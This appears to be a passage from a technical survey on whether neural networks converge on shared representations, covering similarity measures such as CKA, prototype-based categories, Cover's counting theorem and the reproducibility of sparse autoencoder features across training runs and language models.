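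Another theorem applies to minimal networks, meaning roughly those with no redundant units in any layer. If two such networks match linearly at the last layer, the units in their earlier layers must match too, except for a negligible set of possible weights. Networks with the same output scores match linearly at the last layer, so two minimal networks that behave the same would nearly always have the same units throughout, and would therefore share features in the sense of single units.

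It is unclear how close real networks come to these conditions, since most have far more weights than their training data seems to require. Yamins and Nayebi respond that the relevant comparison is with the width of each layer, not the total number of weights. They add that larger language models still reach lower losses, which suggests that the extra capacity is useful. They expect the share of required units to be moderate or high in many networks, but say that estimating it will take experiments such as pruning.

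This response is only partial. A network may use all of its units even though a narrower one could reach the same loss, and the theorem's guarantee depends on the narrower network. If researchers can remove half of a layer's units and retrain the network to the same loss, the theorem guarantees matches for at most half of the original units.

The linear match is also only approximate in practice. The linear maps described earlier between different families of language models predicted only about half of the variation. One version of the theorem allows for small errors, but Yamins and Nayebi haven't calculated its constants, so we don't yet know how good the fit needs to be. They also describe a comparison by Thobani and colleagues of image classifiers trained from different seeds, in which linear maps fitted well before each nonlinear step and much worse after it. If nearly all the units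 matched, the fit should have stayed good, so many of them probably differ.

The theorem compares two solutions to the same task, so it doesn't apply to a vision model and a language model. It also covers only some parts of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. It applies to the neurons inside each block, whose values pass through a nonlinear function, and in a modified form to the attention mechanism. It doesn't apply to the axes of the residual stream, the running list of numbers to which each block adds its results. Researchers often look there for directions that represent concepts such as truthfulness.

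Matching units don't guarantee matching distances either, because one network may contain more copies of a unit than another. If the four-point model A had sixteen copies of its second unit, it would have the same distances as model C, which multiplies that unit by four. The CKA between the original A and this copied version is only 0.73, although both contain the same distinct units.

### Matching units in trained networks

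The best evidence for shared units comes from vision and hearing. Khosla and colleagues (2024) compared artificial networks with one another and with the sensory areas of the brain. Randomly rotating one system's representations made its units match another system's less well, which would not happen if the units were arbitrary. The original match was also fairly close to the best that any rotation could achieve, according to de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*.

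De Varda and colleagues applied the same test to the residual streams of 12 language models. They gave the models 627 sentences, paired each unit in one model with the most strongly correlated unit in another, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 for the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation. The original axes did better in all 12 comparisons, so the advantage is real, but random axes still gave more than nine tenths of the correlation. The best rotation they could find did far better than either.

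The result was similar for features that people have labelled, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is. Single units tracked these features slightly better than random axes did, but much worse than the axes of the best rotation. A single rotation worked well for all 16 tasks, so these language models have one set of axes that suits several human distinctions, and those axes differ from the models' individual units.

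Yamins and Nayebi's theory exempts the residual stream, so it doesn't predict even this slight preference. Most of the preference develops during training. In pairs of Pythia models trained from different seeds, the advantage of the original axes averaged 0.003 before training and 0.014 at the end. One possible cause is Adam, a standard training algorithm that adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions.

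The neurons inside the blocks are a fairer test of the theory. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) found that only 1–5% of neurons respond to the same inputs across GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. Changing only the seed is about the smallest change possible, so the result suggests how much similarity to expect between models that differ more.

*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025), a follow-up study of five models, found that universal neurons appear early in training and that over 80% of them remain universal at later stages. Switching them off made the models' predictions significantly worse, so the models rely on them.

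These neurons are cases of shared features, but if GPT-2 came close to meeting the conditions of the theorem, most of its neurons should have counterparts in the other models. A lower correlation threshold would count more neurons, but a figure this low still suggests that GPT-2 is far from minimal, or that the linear match between the models is too rough for the theorem to apply.

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) reports failed attempts to carry an explanation from one network to another. The networks were small transformers with about 104,000 parameters, trained from different seeds to track nested brackets. McCann used one network to predict how much switching off each component would affect the other networks. The predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69, well below the 0.99 that McCann had set as the standard.

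McCann proposes that the networks perform the same computation in rotated coordinates. The main evidence comes from dictionaries learned by sparse autoencoders. A dictionary trained on the first network reconstructed the second network's representations worse than a constant guess would. After McCann fitted a single rotation between the two networks, the dictionary worked nearly as well on the second network as on the first. The same was true of nine 70-million-parameter versions of Pythia trained from different seeds. Networks with the same outputs could have final representations related by any invertible linear map. Rotations also preserve distances, so the success of a rotation suggests that these networks share much of their distance geometry as well.

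McCann also argues that the rotations are completely random, which would mean that individual units have no counterparts in the other network. One piece of evidence is that each fitted rotation of Pythia's 512 units was as far from the identity as a random rotation would be, to within 0.1%. But the distance would be almost exactly the same if the two networks had identical units in a different order, because it compares only units with the same number. McCann also checked the rotations' eigenvalues, but this is weak evidence too, because the eigenvalues of a large random reordering are spread almost as evenly as those of a random rotation.

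The test used by de Varda and colleagues distinguishes a reordering from a rotation because it allows any unit to be paired with any other. They applied it to two 160-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different seeds. The correlation between paired units was 0.30, and a random rotation lowered it by only about as much as it did for unrelated models. If the two models had the same units in a different order, the correlation before rotation would have been close to 1. McCann is therefore probably right that most of the difference is a rotation of the axes, although the axes are not completely random.

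## How categories are drawn in a shared geometry

Distances define categories only when combined with a rule for dividing the space, so two networks with the same geometry could still divide it differently. The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors has a well-known account of the rule people use.

### Prototypes and boundaries

In Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, things are points in a space whose dimensions are qualities such as size or hue. Each category has a prototype, its most typical member, and a thing belongs to the category whose prototype is nearest. Each dimension also has a weight, which sets how much differences along it count toward distance.

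If each point is assigned to the category whose prototype is nearest in straight-line distance, the categories form convex regions, meaning that anything lying between two members of a category is also a member. Gärdenfors treats convexity as a mark of natural concepts, partly because it makes them easy to learn. Someone who remembers the prototypes can work out which category any other point belongs to.

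Suppose two people sort vessels by width and height in centimetres. Both have a cup prototype at (8, 9). The first learned "bowl" from salad bowls and has a bowl prototype at (18, 7), while the second learned it from rice bowls and has one at (14, 7).

| Vessel | Distance to the cup prototype | To the first person's bowl prototype | To the second person's bowl prototype | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
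| mug (8, 10) | 1.0 | 10.4 | 6.7 | cup for both |
| wide teacup (12, 8) | 4.1 | 6.1 | 2.2 | cup for the first, bowl for the second |
| cereal bowl (15, 6) | 7.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 | bowl for both |

The wide teacup changes category, while the mug and the cereal bowl keep theirs because they lie further from the boundary. The distances among the three vessels are the same for both people, so CKA, RSA and mKNN would all show perfect agreement.

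Changing the weights can also move an item into another category. A vessel at (14, 10) is a bowl for the first person, at a distance of 5.0 from the bowl prototype and 6.1 from the cup prototype. If differences in height count double, the distances become 7.2 and 6.3, and the vessel becomes a cup. But new weights also change the distances among the vessels, so a similarity score could detect the change.

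The last layer of an image classifier gives each class a score, and the classifier picks the class with the highest one. This is the class with the nearest prototype if each class's weights are its prototype's coordinates and its score includes a constant of minus half the prototype's squared length. Two classifiers can therefore have identical representations just before the last layer and still draw different boundaries if their last layers differ.

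Gärdenfors adds criteria for good categories, such as being informative and easy to tell apart. These criteria narrow the choice but don't guarantee a single best set of categories for a given space.

### How many divisions a geometry allows

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways a flat cut can divide a set of points. Orhan (2014) gives a short proof in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. For p points in N dimensions and cuts through the origin, the number is twice the sum of the binomial coefficients C(p − 1, i) for i from 0 to N − 1. If the cut doesn't have to pass through the origin, N increases by one, so N is 3 for a line in a plane.

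A straight line can therefore produce 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 ways of labelling four points in a plane 0 or 1, as long as no three lie on one line. Adding the fourth point last confirms this count. A line can produce all 8 labellings of the first three points. For 6 of these, the line can pass through the fourth point, and shifting it slightly puts that point on either side, so these 6 give 12 labellings of the four points. The other 2 give one each, which makes 14.

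In model A, where cat, dog, truck and car form a rectangle, no line can separate the cat and car from the dog and truck, which accounts for the two missing labellings. A line can make every other division, including separating any one of the four from the other three.

In spaces with many dimensions, flat cuts can separate even more of the possible categories. In a layer with at least 1,024 units, a flat cut can divide 1,024 pictures in general position into two groups in any of the 2^1024 possible ways. This would be true of two unrelated networks as well. So if a probe separates some category in both networks on a set this small, and nobody tests it on new pictures, its success is no evidence that the networks have anything in common.

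A flat cut is more informative when it separates a larger set of points. Flat cuts can produce half of the possible labellings when there are twice as many points as dimensions, and that share soon falls towards zero as points are added. With a million pictures and 1,024 units, they can produce almost none of the possible labellings, so a flat cut that separates the animals from the vehicles gives some information about how the network has arranged them. But flat cuts could still produce more than 10^3,500 other labellings of the same pictures.

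Cover's theorem also does not account for the width of the gap between two groups. A cut through a wide gap is easier to find and more robust to noise than one that passes between nearly identical pictures, so a network seems more likely to rely on it. Harvey and colleagues provide a way to look beyond average agreement by calculating, from two networks' similarity tables, the targets on which the networks' best linear readouts agree most and least. A researcher could use this to check whether two networks with a high CKA disagree sharply on a particular division.

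A shared geometry thus makes the same divisions available to two networks without showing which of them either network uses.

### Coarse categories as the thing that converges

The counting argument treats all divisions alike, but in trained networks some stand out far more than others. The similarity scores may mostly reflect these prominent divisions, in which case they would be evidence of shared categories rather than shared structure.

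*Dogs aren't Cars* (2026) argues that when the pictures span many categories, CKA mostly measures agreement on the categories and hardly measures agreement on individual pictures. One can split each representation into its class average and a deviation from that average. CKA squares the amount of variation along each direction, so one large direction outweighs many small ones.

Suppose that half the variation in each of two models lies along one direction, which separates animals from vehicles. The other half is spread evenly over ten directions that are unrelated across the two models. CKA squares each direction's share of the variation, so the large direction contributes 0.5² = 0.25 and the ten small ones contribute 10 × 0.05² = 0.025 in total. With many pictures, CKA is about 0.25 / 0.275 = 0.91, even though the models share only the distinction between animals and vehicles. On pictures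 of animals alone, CKA would be close to zero.

In one task of the 2026 Re-Align Challenge, entrants chose 1,000 pictures that would make about 141 vision models as dissimilar as possible by average CKA. The winning entry, *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, used only pictures of dogs and their wild relatives, and brought the average CKA down to about 0.45. Its explanation is that convolutional networks arrange dogs by texture and background, vision transformers by pose and outline, and models trained with text by the kind of scene.

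That figure is close to a worst case, because a search algorithm chose the pictures from 6,250 candidates to lower CKA. Ordinary dog photographs would presumably score higher. The candidates also came from 125 ImageNet classes, mostly breeds, so restricting the pictures to dogs removed broad categories but left narrow ones. But some of the remaining 0.45 may be chance agreement.

A companion task was to find the models that agree most. These were small convolutional networks, a result the organisers of Re-Align also singled out. *Dogs aren't Cars* suggests that these networks lack the capacity for structure of their own and keep little beyond what any competent classifier needs. Huh and colleagues found that more capable vision models are more alike, which seems to conflict with this result. But they measured similarity by nearest neighbours, so both results could be right.

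Models can also agree on how items are arranged within a category. Language models, as described earlier, order the captions within an ImageNet class almost identically. Among vision models, Koepke and colleagues found that the rank correlation between distances was about 0.95 within a model family and about 0.82 between DINOv2 and DINOv3, which they count as separate families. Those figures cover all the classes together, so they don't directly contradict the result for dogs, but they suggest that the fine arrangement is far from arbitrary when two models receive the same kind of input.

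Still, the objection holds at the coarse level. The broad layout that vision and language models share can't simply come from ImageNet labels, since DINOv2 and the language models weren't trained as ImageNet classifiers. When groups lie far apart, like the mug and the cereal bowl, almost any reasonable rule for drawing categories will separate them, so the geometry nearly determines the partition.

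It is less clear how far this extends beyond familiar objects. *Are You Thinking What I am Thinking?* (2026) found that cats, dogs and cars occupied distinct regions in networks of two different architectures, with cats and dogs closer to each other than to cars. For these three concepts, the five ImageNet classes the networks assigned most often covered 89–99% of the pictures, compared with only 37–63% for the other human concepts in the test. ImageNet has many classes for dogs and cars, so part of this contrast may reflect the available labels.

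### Human categories and typical members

Those tests used labelled photographs. In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared language models directly with people, using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s. People in those experiments judged how good an example of its category each item was, for instance how good an example of a bird a robin or a penguin is. The combined data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

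The researchers took the items' vectors from more than 40 models, with 300 million to 72 billion parameters, and grouped them with k-means, which looks for a set number of clusters with the least spread around their centres. They compared the clusters with the human categories using adjusted mutual information, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for identical groupings. Scores averaged about 0.45 for the vectors that enter the first layer and reached about 0.55 at the best layer.

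Model size made little difference. BERT-large, a 2018 model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, at least as high as models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, also came close to the language models. In snapshots taken throughout OLMo-7B's training, the score rose from near zero to about 0.45 in roughly the first fifth of training, then increased slowly. Coarse human categories therefore seem fairly easy to learn from text, and learning them may not require a sophisticated model of the world.

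The models agreed with people much less about which members of a category are typical. Shani and colleagues ranked each category's members by how close their vectors were to the vector for the category's name, then compared that ranking with people's typicality ratings. The rank correlation was 0.38 for BERT and below 0.2 for most models. The layers that best reproduced the categories also matched the typicality ratings less well than the input vectors did.

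These results suggest agreement on boundaries without agreement on prototypes, but do not establish either part. A score of 0.55 is well above chance but well short of a match. The researchers told k-means how many categories to find, and all the items came from categories in the test, so the models didn't have to work out which categories were worth having. The score also measures agreement with people rather than between models, so two models could each score 0.55 while departing from the human categories in different ways.

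One weakness of the typicality test is that it uses the vector for the word "bird" as the prototype, whereas in Gärdenfors's theory a prototype can be the average of the examples someone has met. The word "bird" appears in many contexts that have nothing to do with typical birds, so an average over robins, sparrows and penguins might have matched people's ratings better. The test also doesn't measure how well a model would rank birds if asked directly, and it left out closed models, whose vectors researchers can't obtain.

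Shani and colleagues also scored groupings by adding the number of bits of information they retain about the items to the spread of items within each group, with lower scores meaning greater efficiency. The clusters found by k-means always scored better than the human categories. This is unsurprising, since k-means minimises spread, but it means that the human categories are not the tightest groups in the models' geometry, so distances alone would not lead a learner to them.

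### Whether clusters depend on the space

If a network's categories are clusters in its geometry, changing the geometry could change the categories. Commenters debated this point under *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, an online essay that describes concepts as clusters in a space of things.

One commenter objected that colours that cluster in RGB coordinates (red, green and blue) often don't cluster in HSL coordinates (hue, saturation and lightness). The conversion is invertible for all colours except greys, so it loses almost no information. For example, on the usual RGB scale from 0 to 255, a dark red (60, 0, 0) is 85 from a dark green (0, 60, 0) and 100 from a medium red (160, 0, 0), so a rule that joins the closest pair would group the two dark colours. In HSL, with each coordinate running from 0 to 1, the dark red is 0.33 from the dark green and 0.20 from the medium red, so the same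 rule would group the two reds. The commenter concluded that clusters are natural only if the choice of space is natural.

Another commenter replied that concepts don't need clusters. In the commenter's example, dots are drawn from a mixture of two bell-shaped distributions and then put through a smooth, invertible warp. The clumps disappear, but the shortest description of the dots is still that each comes from one of two sources, and one can guess fairly well which source a given dot came from.

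The mathematics supports part of this reply. Suppose that at some point the first source contributes a density of 0.3 and the second 0.1, so a dot there has a 75% chance of coming from the first. If the warp stretches the space fivefold around that point, the densities fall to 0.06 and 0.02, but the chance is still 75%. No invertible warp changes these probabilities. So if an invertible map related two networks exactly, the probability that a given input came from the first source would be the same in both, however much the map distorted distances.

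Finding the two sources is harder. If any warp is allowed, we can't tell from the data that there were two, because in one dimension some warp turns any smooth distribution into a single bell curve. The commenter avoids this problem by looking for the shortest description, which favours simple sources and simple warps. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) makes assumptions of this kind explicit and proves that data can determine both the hidden sources and the map when the sources are a mixture of bell curves and the map consists of flat pieces joined together, as in a ReLU network. Whether the inputs to real networks come from anything like such a mixture is an empirical question.

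Both commenters are therefore partly right. Clusters based on distance depend on the space. A definition based on probability avoids this, but only by adding a distribution over inputs and a preference for certain explanations, which play the same role as Gärdenfors's prototypes and weights. *What are the true clusters?* (2015), a paper on the philosophy of cluster analysis, notes that a true cluster has no generally accepted definition, because what makes a clustering good depends on its purpose. It recommends that researchers state which kind of cluster they need before they judge a method. Two networks with the same training objective arguably have the same purpose, which is a reason to expect them to form similar categories. That reason is weaker for a vision model and a language model, whose purposes overlap less.

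### Boundary cases

The choice of rule matters most for inputs near a category boundary, and there is fairly direct evidence that networks with similar geometry place these boundaries differently. *Revisiting the Relation between Robustness and Universality* (Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich, 2025) studied image classifiers trained to resist adversarial attacks, which are small alterations to a picture designed to change a network's answer. Among seven convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, stronger resistance went with more similar representations by four measures, but also with less agreement on which class a picture belonged to.

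When the researchers compared the most resistant networks, all three measures of overall geometry, including CKA, showed higher similarity on pictures that two networks classified differently than on pictures they classified alike. This is the opposite of what we would expect if differences in representation explained the disagreements. Overlap among the ten nearest neighbours was lower for the disputed pictures, but by less than one neighbour. It is not clear why the overall scores were higher, but they describe whole sets of pictures, and the disputed and undisputed sets probably differ in content.

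Klabunde and colleagues then replaced each network's last layer with a new one, trained the same way for every network. The new layers' predictions matched more often than the original ones' had, even though they were less accurate. The only exceptions involved the smallest network. Much of the disagreement had therefore come from how the original last layers divided up a similar geometry. The result also shows that similar geometry, the same labels and the same training method together produce fairly similar boundaries.

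These findings come from a narrow setting. Adversarial training lowers accuracy (one network fell from 70% to 53%), which leaves more pictures that networks may classify differently, and on two smaller datasets three of the four similarity measures showed no reliable increase. The findings also do not show that geometry is unrelated to behaviour. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) compared eight measures across vision models and found that CKA and the Procrustes distance tracked the models' behaviour better than linear prediction did. A similarity score can be useful for identifying which models behave alike even if it poorly predicts the pictures on which they will differ.

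Category boundaries can also lie where no ordinary picture falls. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* gives the example of an image classifier that recognises apples as reliably as people do, but confidently labels an apple a toaster once someone adds noise that people barely notice. Fort and colleagues reduced this problem by training classifiers on several resolutions of each picture at once. The alterations that still caused errors made sense to people, such as turning an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and adding spikes. The boundary's position therefore depended on a design choice, and tests on ordinary photographs would have revealed little of the difference.

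Whether networks share partitions depends on how fine the partitions are. The evidence favours shared coarse partitions, such as animals and vehicles, which counts against a strict version of the structural reading. Fine partitions are probably shared between language models, but mostly not between vision and language models, and whether vision models share them with each other is disputed. Networks with nearly the same geometry can still classify boundary cases differently, so these cases give the structural reading its strongest support.

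## Whether extracted features match across runs and models

Similarity scores and fitted maps compare whole representations, so they can't show directly whether two models use the same units. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) make this easier to check by producing a list of features, each with a direction and a record of when it is active. If two models share discrete units and SAEs find them, the two lists should match entry by entry. Comparing individual neurons would be even simpler, but few of them match even between GPT-2 models that differ only in their random seeds.

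A difference between the feature lists extracted from two models is weak evidence that the models differ if two lists from the same model differ just as much, so it helps to first measure how well SAEs agree on the same model.

### From a representation to a list of features

An SAE is a small network that learns from the representations a larger network computes at one layer. A typical SAE for GPT-2 takes a representation of 768 numbers and processes it in three steps:

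1. For each of 16,384 features, the encoder computes a weighted sum of the 768 numbers.
2. A sparsity rule sets most of the results to zero. A TopK SAE, for instance, keeps only the k largest, and k might be 64.
3. The decoder multiplies each remaining number, which is the feature's activation, by that feature's direction in the 768-dimensional space, and adds up the results.

Training adjusts the weights and directions until the sum closely reproduces the original representation. The full set of directions is the dictionary.

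Dictionaries have far more entries than the layer has units because many researchers believe that networks represent more features than they have units. A network can do this by giving them overlapping directions, as long as only a few features are active at once.

Suppose a dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The point (3, 4) is three times the first plus four times the second, but also five times the third. An SAE that favours few active features would use the third. If that direction were missing, the SAE could still reconstruct the point perfectly from the other two, so good reconstruction doesn't show that a dictionary has the right directions. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, describes the entries of a dictionary as candidates for the model's features, and warns that an SAE can return a reconstruction even when the real features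 violate its assumptions.

### Two dictionaries for one model

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. They matched the features of one SAE one-to-one with those of another to maximize total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. That threshold allows angles of up to about 46 degrees, which is still much closer than chance would produce, because random directions in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

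Two dictionaries of 131,000 features for a layer of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features. Smaller dictionaries of about 33,000 features for Pythia-160M shared 42%. Across nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a one-line description predicted its activity well. Yet its similarity to the feature it was paired with in the other dictionary was only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

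Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and checked each feature of one dictionary against the other 95. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. About 52% of features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the runs, and about 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%. These reappearance rates are higher than Paulo and Belrose's partly because only the decoder directions had to match, and probably also because the dictionaries were smaller.

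Removing stable features from the reconstruction made GPT-2's next-word predictions much worse, while removing four times as many unstable features, to compensate for how rarely they fire, made only a modest difference. Unstable features also tended to respond to surface patterns. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatically generated descriptions, compared with 11% for stable features.

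Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, found a similar pattern by comparing when features fire instead of their directions. They ranked the features in dictionaries for three small language models by energy, the average squared activation. The weakest features, which together had 10% of the total energy, accounted for 28–40% of the disagreement between runs, while the strongest, which had half the energy, accounted for 16–29%. All these averages give little weight to rare inputs, so a feature that seldom fires may still matter when it does.

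### Subspaces that recur

Individual unstable features rarely reappeared in other runs, but the region they occupied did. Gerasimov and colleagues took the main directions among one run's unstable features and found that these approximated other runs' unstable features nearly as well as that run's own. They suggest that different runs often use different axes for the same region.

They built an artificial example to check that this could happen:

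1. They chose 100 directions in a space with 32 dimensions. Eighty of them were generic, and the other 20 all lay in one plane.
2. They made each data point by picking eight of the 100 directions and adding them up.
3. They trained TopK SAEs on these points from several seeds.
4. They compared the learned features with one another and with the true directions.

Features for the 80 generic directions reappeared in nearly every run and closely matched the true directions. Features for the 20 directions in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time and matched poorly, although the runs agreed on the region more than chance would predict. This makes sense because two directions are enough to describe any position in a plane, and many different pairs work equally well.

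The region in GPT-2 is much larger than a plane. By one measure, the unstable features effectively fill about 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Some of that difference may arise because there are far fewer unstable features. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial example shows a possible mechanism but doesn't prove that it produces every unstable feature in a real model.

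### More data, sparsity and crowding

More training data makes dictionaries more reproducible, but probably not fully reproducible. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with up to 50 million tokens and compared them with a reference trained on 500 million, using Paulo and Belrose's criterion. For a variant of TopK, the share of matching features rose from 2.2% at 5 million tokens to 16.9% at 25 million and 28.9% at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to the reference with much less data, so an SAE can reconstruct activations accurately before its features stabilize.

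These percentages may overstate how well different seeds would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples, the feature has the same index number in both dictionaries. With thousands of features, matching index numbers would be very unlikely unless the two runs started from the same initial weights.

Ghosh and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, training on a subset of the data eventually gives the same features as training on all of it. One condition is that the training objective has a single best set of features, which no amount of data can guarantee. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training data from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first and then levelled off at about 8%.

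The sparsity rule matters too. The table gives some of their results for one layer of GPT-2, with 16,384 features in every dictionary.

| Type of SAE | Active features per input | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty on activations | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each feature) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
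| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |

*Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) found a much sharper drop in stability at higher values of k in Pythia-70M. After a billion tokens, 64% of features were stable across three seeds with k = 64, 56% with k = 128 and only 3% with k = 256. Most features at k = 256 never fired, but even among those that did, only about 16% were stable.

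In a single run, the best single predictor of which features would reappear in other runs was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. A randomly chosen stable feature was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one about 82% of the time. The researchers had expected the opposite, because they thought crowded regions would leave more freedom to choose different axes.

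One possible explanation is that a crowded feature simply has more chances to match something. To test this, they compared when the matched features fired. The activations of matched pairs had a median correlation of 0.90, compared with at most 0.03 for the second-best match, so the pairs seem to be the same feature. This result is compatible with Gerasimov and colleagues' explanation, because it concerns features that reappear and theirs concerns features that don't. In a region with hundreds of dimensions, features can share a subspace without being close neighbours.

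### Splitting and absorption

Some mismatches arise because one dictionary divides the same material more finely than another. In feature splitting, several specific features replace a general one. For example, a small dictionary might have one feature for the word "United", while a larger one has separate features for "United States" and "United Kingdom".

In absorption, a specific feature takes over part of a general feature's role. Paulo and Belrose mention a feature for words that start with L and another for "lion". Because the "lion" feature can also carry the first-letter information, the general feature may not activate on "lion". It then activates on words starting with L, with an exception that can't be guessed from its description.

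Whether split features count as a match depends on the measure. Suvorikova and colleagues analyse a feature that splits into pieces with the same direction, each active on different inputs. The activation similarity between the original and a piece is the square root of that piece's share of the energy. Two pieces with 64% and 36% of the energy have similarities of 0.8 and 0.6. With five equal pieces, each similarity is about 0.45, so none would pass a threshold of 0.7, although all five have the same direction as the original.

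They also prove that neither measure constrains the other in general. Two features can have identical directions and never fire together, or perpendicular directions and always fire in proportion. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) similarly reports that a feature can have nearly the right direction but not fire when what it supposedly represents occurs.

Investigators partly choose how fine-grained a dictionary is, because the number of features, the sparsity rule and the amount of training all affect which distinctions get their own entry. Two dictionaries with different entries can still describe the same structure at different levels of detail. Paulo and Belrose suggest this when they compare finding features to dividing a space into categories that can be divided again.

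### Dictionaries from different language models

To compare dictionaries from two models, researchers must decide which features correspond, and the result depends heavily on how they decide. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) paired each feature with the one in the other model whose activations correlated with it most strongly on the same text. It then discarded pairs that responded mainly to things like punctuation or spaces, pairs whose five most strongly activating tokens had no keyword in common, and cases in which several features had the same partner. Typically, about 20% of the pairs remained.

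They then scored the dictionaries by checking whether the paired features had similar relations to one another. In middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, SVCCA was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. RSA was only 0.195, although random pairings scored almost zero. SVCCA can be much less sensitive to stretching than RSA, so the two sets of features seem to be related by something like a linear map that changes many of the distances.

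This is evidence of shared relations among a selected group of features. We can infer little from it about the 80% of pairs the researchers removed, and the features in each remaining pair already shared at least one keyword. The method also requires both models to split text into the same tokens. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025) compared two architectures, a transformer and Mamba, and reported that most of the models' features were similar.

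Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026), in *SharedSAE*, avoided having to pair features by training one dictionary for four language models with about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same dictionary entries. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate ones did. When active features were selected separately for each model, the activations of a shared feature correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as those of features paired after separate training. Feature descriptions written for one model often fitted the others too.

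But the training rewards this agreement, because the models often have to use the same active features, and one model's activations have to help reconstruct another's representation. The result shows that a common dictionary is possible, but not that analyzing each model separately would produce it. If a linear map carries one model's representations onto another's, it also carries over any dictionary, including one whose directions are not units in either model.

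Ognev and colleagues partly address this by freezing the dictionary and attaching models that were not used to train it. With only a new encoder and decoder for each model, the frozen dictionary explained about 98% as much variance as the model's own SAE would. That is a harder test, although the new encoder still learns to activate the same features as the original models.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a single SAE used on several models, with an adapter for each that translates its activations into a common space. On the same input, any two models shared about 24 of their 32 active features, even when the SAE had not been trained on one of them. Much of this overlap again comes from the adapters.

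A shared feature doesn't necessarily function the same way in each model. In SharedSAE, the average correlation across models was 0.52 for scores of how closely each feature was tied to particular inputs, and 0.48 for scores of its effect on outputs. Similarly, steering vectors transferred between models have had partial success.

### Universal dimensions in vision models

Vision models provide the best evidence that the features models share are also the ones people can interpret. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, the study of 162 models mentioned earlier, Mahner, Roth and colleagues described each model by 50 dimensions, each of which gives every picture a score of zero or more. For every pair of models, they matched the dimensions one to one. They then measured how well each dimension agreed with its partners across all the other models, on a scale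 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Even the most widely shared dimension scored only 0.54 across models, whereas repeated analyses of the same model typically agreed at 0.84.

People then judged what the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of about a thousand dimensions had in common. They found no clear pattern in 78% of the least shared dimensions and 4% of the most shared ones. In 80% of the most shared dimensions, the pictures had an object or concept in common, sometimes along with a visual similarity.

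This is a difficulty for a strict structural reading, because the method wasn't given any concepts to look for. Shared training labels can't fully explain the result, since the collection included models trained without labels. The rule against negative scores may make the dimensions easier to interpret and match, but it applied equally to the dimensions that didn't recur.

The dimensions are graded, though, so they don't mark boundaries between categories. Mahner and colleagues found that category membership could not fully explain the dimensions' agreement with human judgments and with activity in the monkey visual cortex. They interpreted this as convergence on conceptual structure rather than on one set of categories. The dimensions found in only one model also contributed about as much to that model's similarity table as the shared ones did. A model could therefore share many interpretable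 features with others and still organise much of its representation differently.

### Missing units or a missed target

An unstable dictionary could mean that the model has no discrete units, or only that the SAE failed to find them. The artificial example shows that instability alone isn't enough to tell which is true. The researchers had put 20 discrete directions in the plane, and the SAEs still missed them.

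The GPT-2 results also show that some of the instability comes from the method used to extract features. The unstable share ranged from 0.3% to 11.8% across sparsity rules, even though the model was the same. The most stable dictionary explained less variance, so it may have become stable by leaving out the difficult parts. But Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled features from several runs and started new dictionaries from the most reproducible ones. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones. A better procedure can therefore find at least some features that a single run misses.

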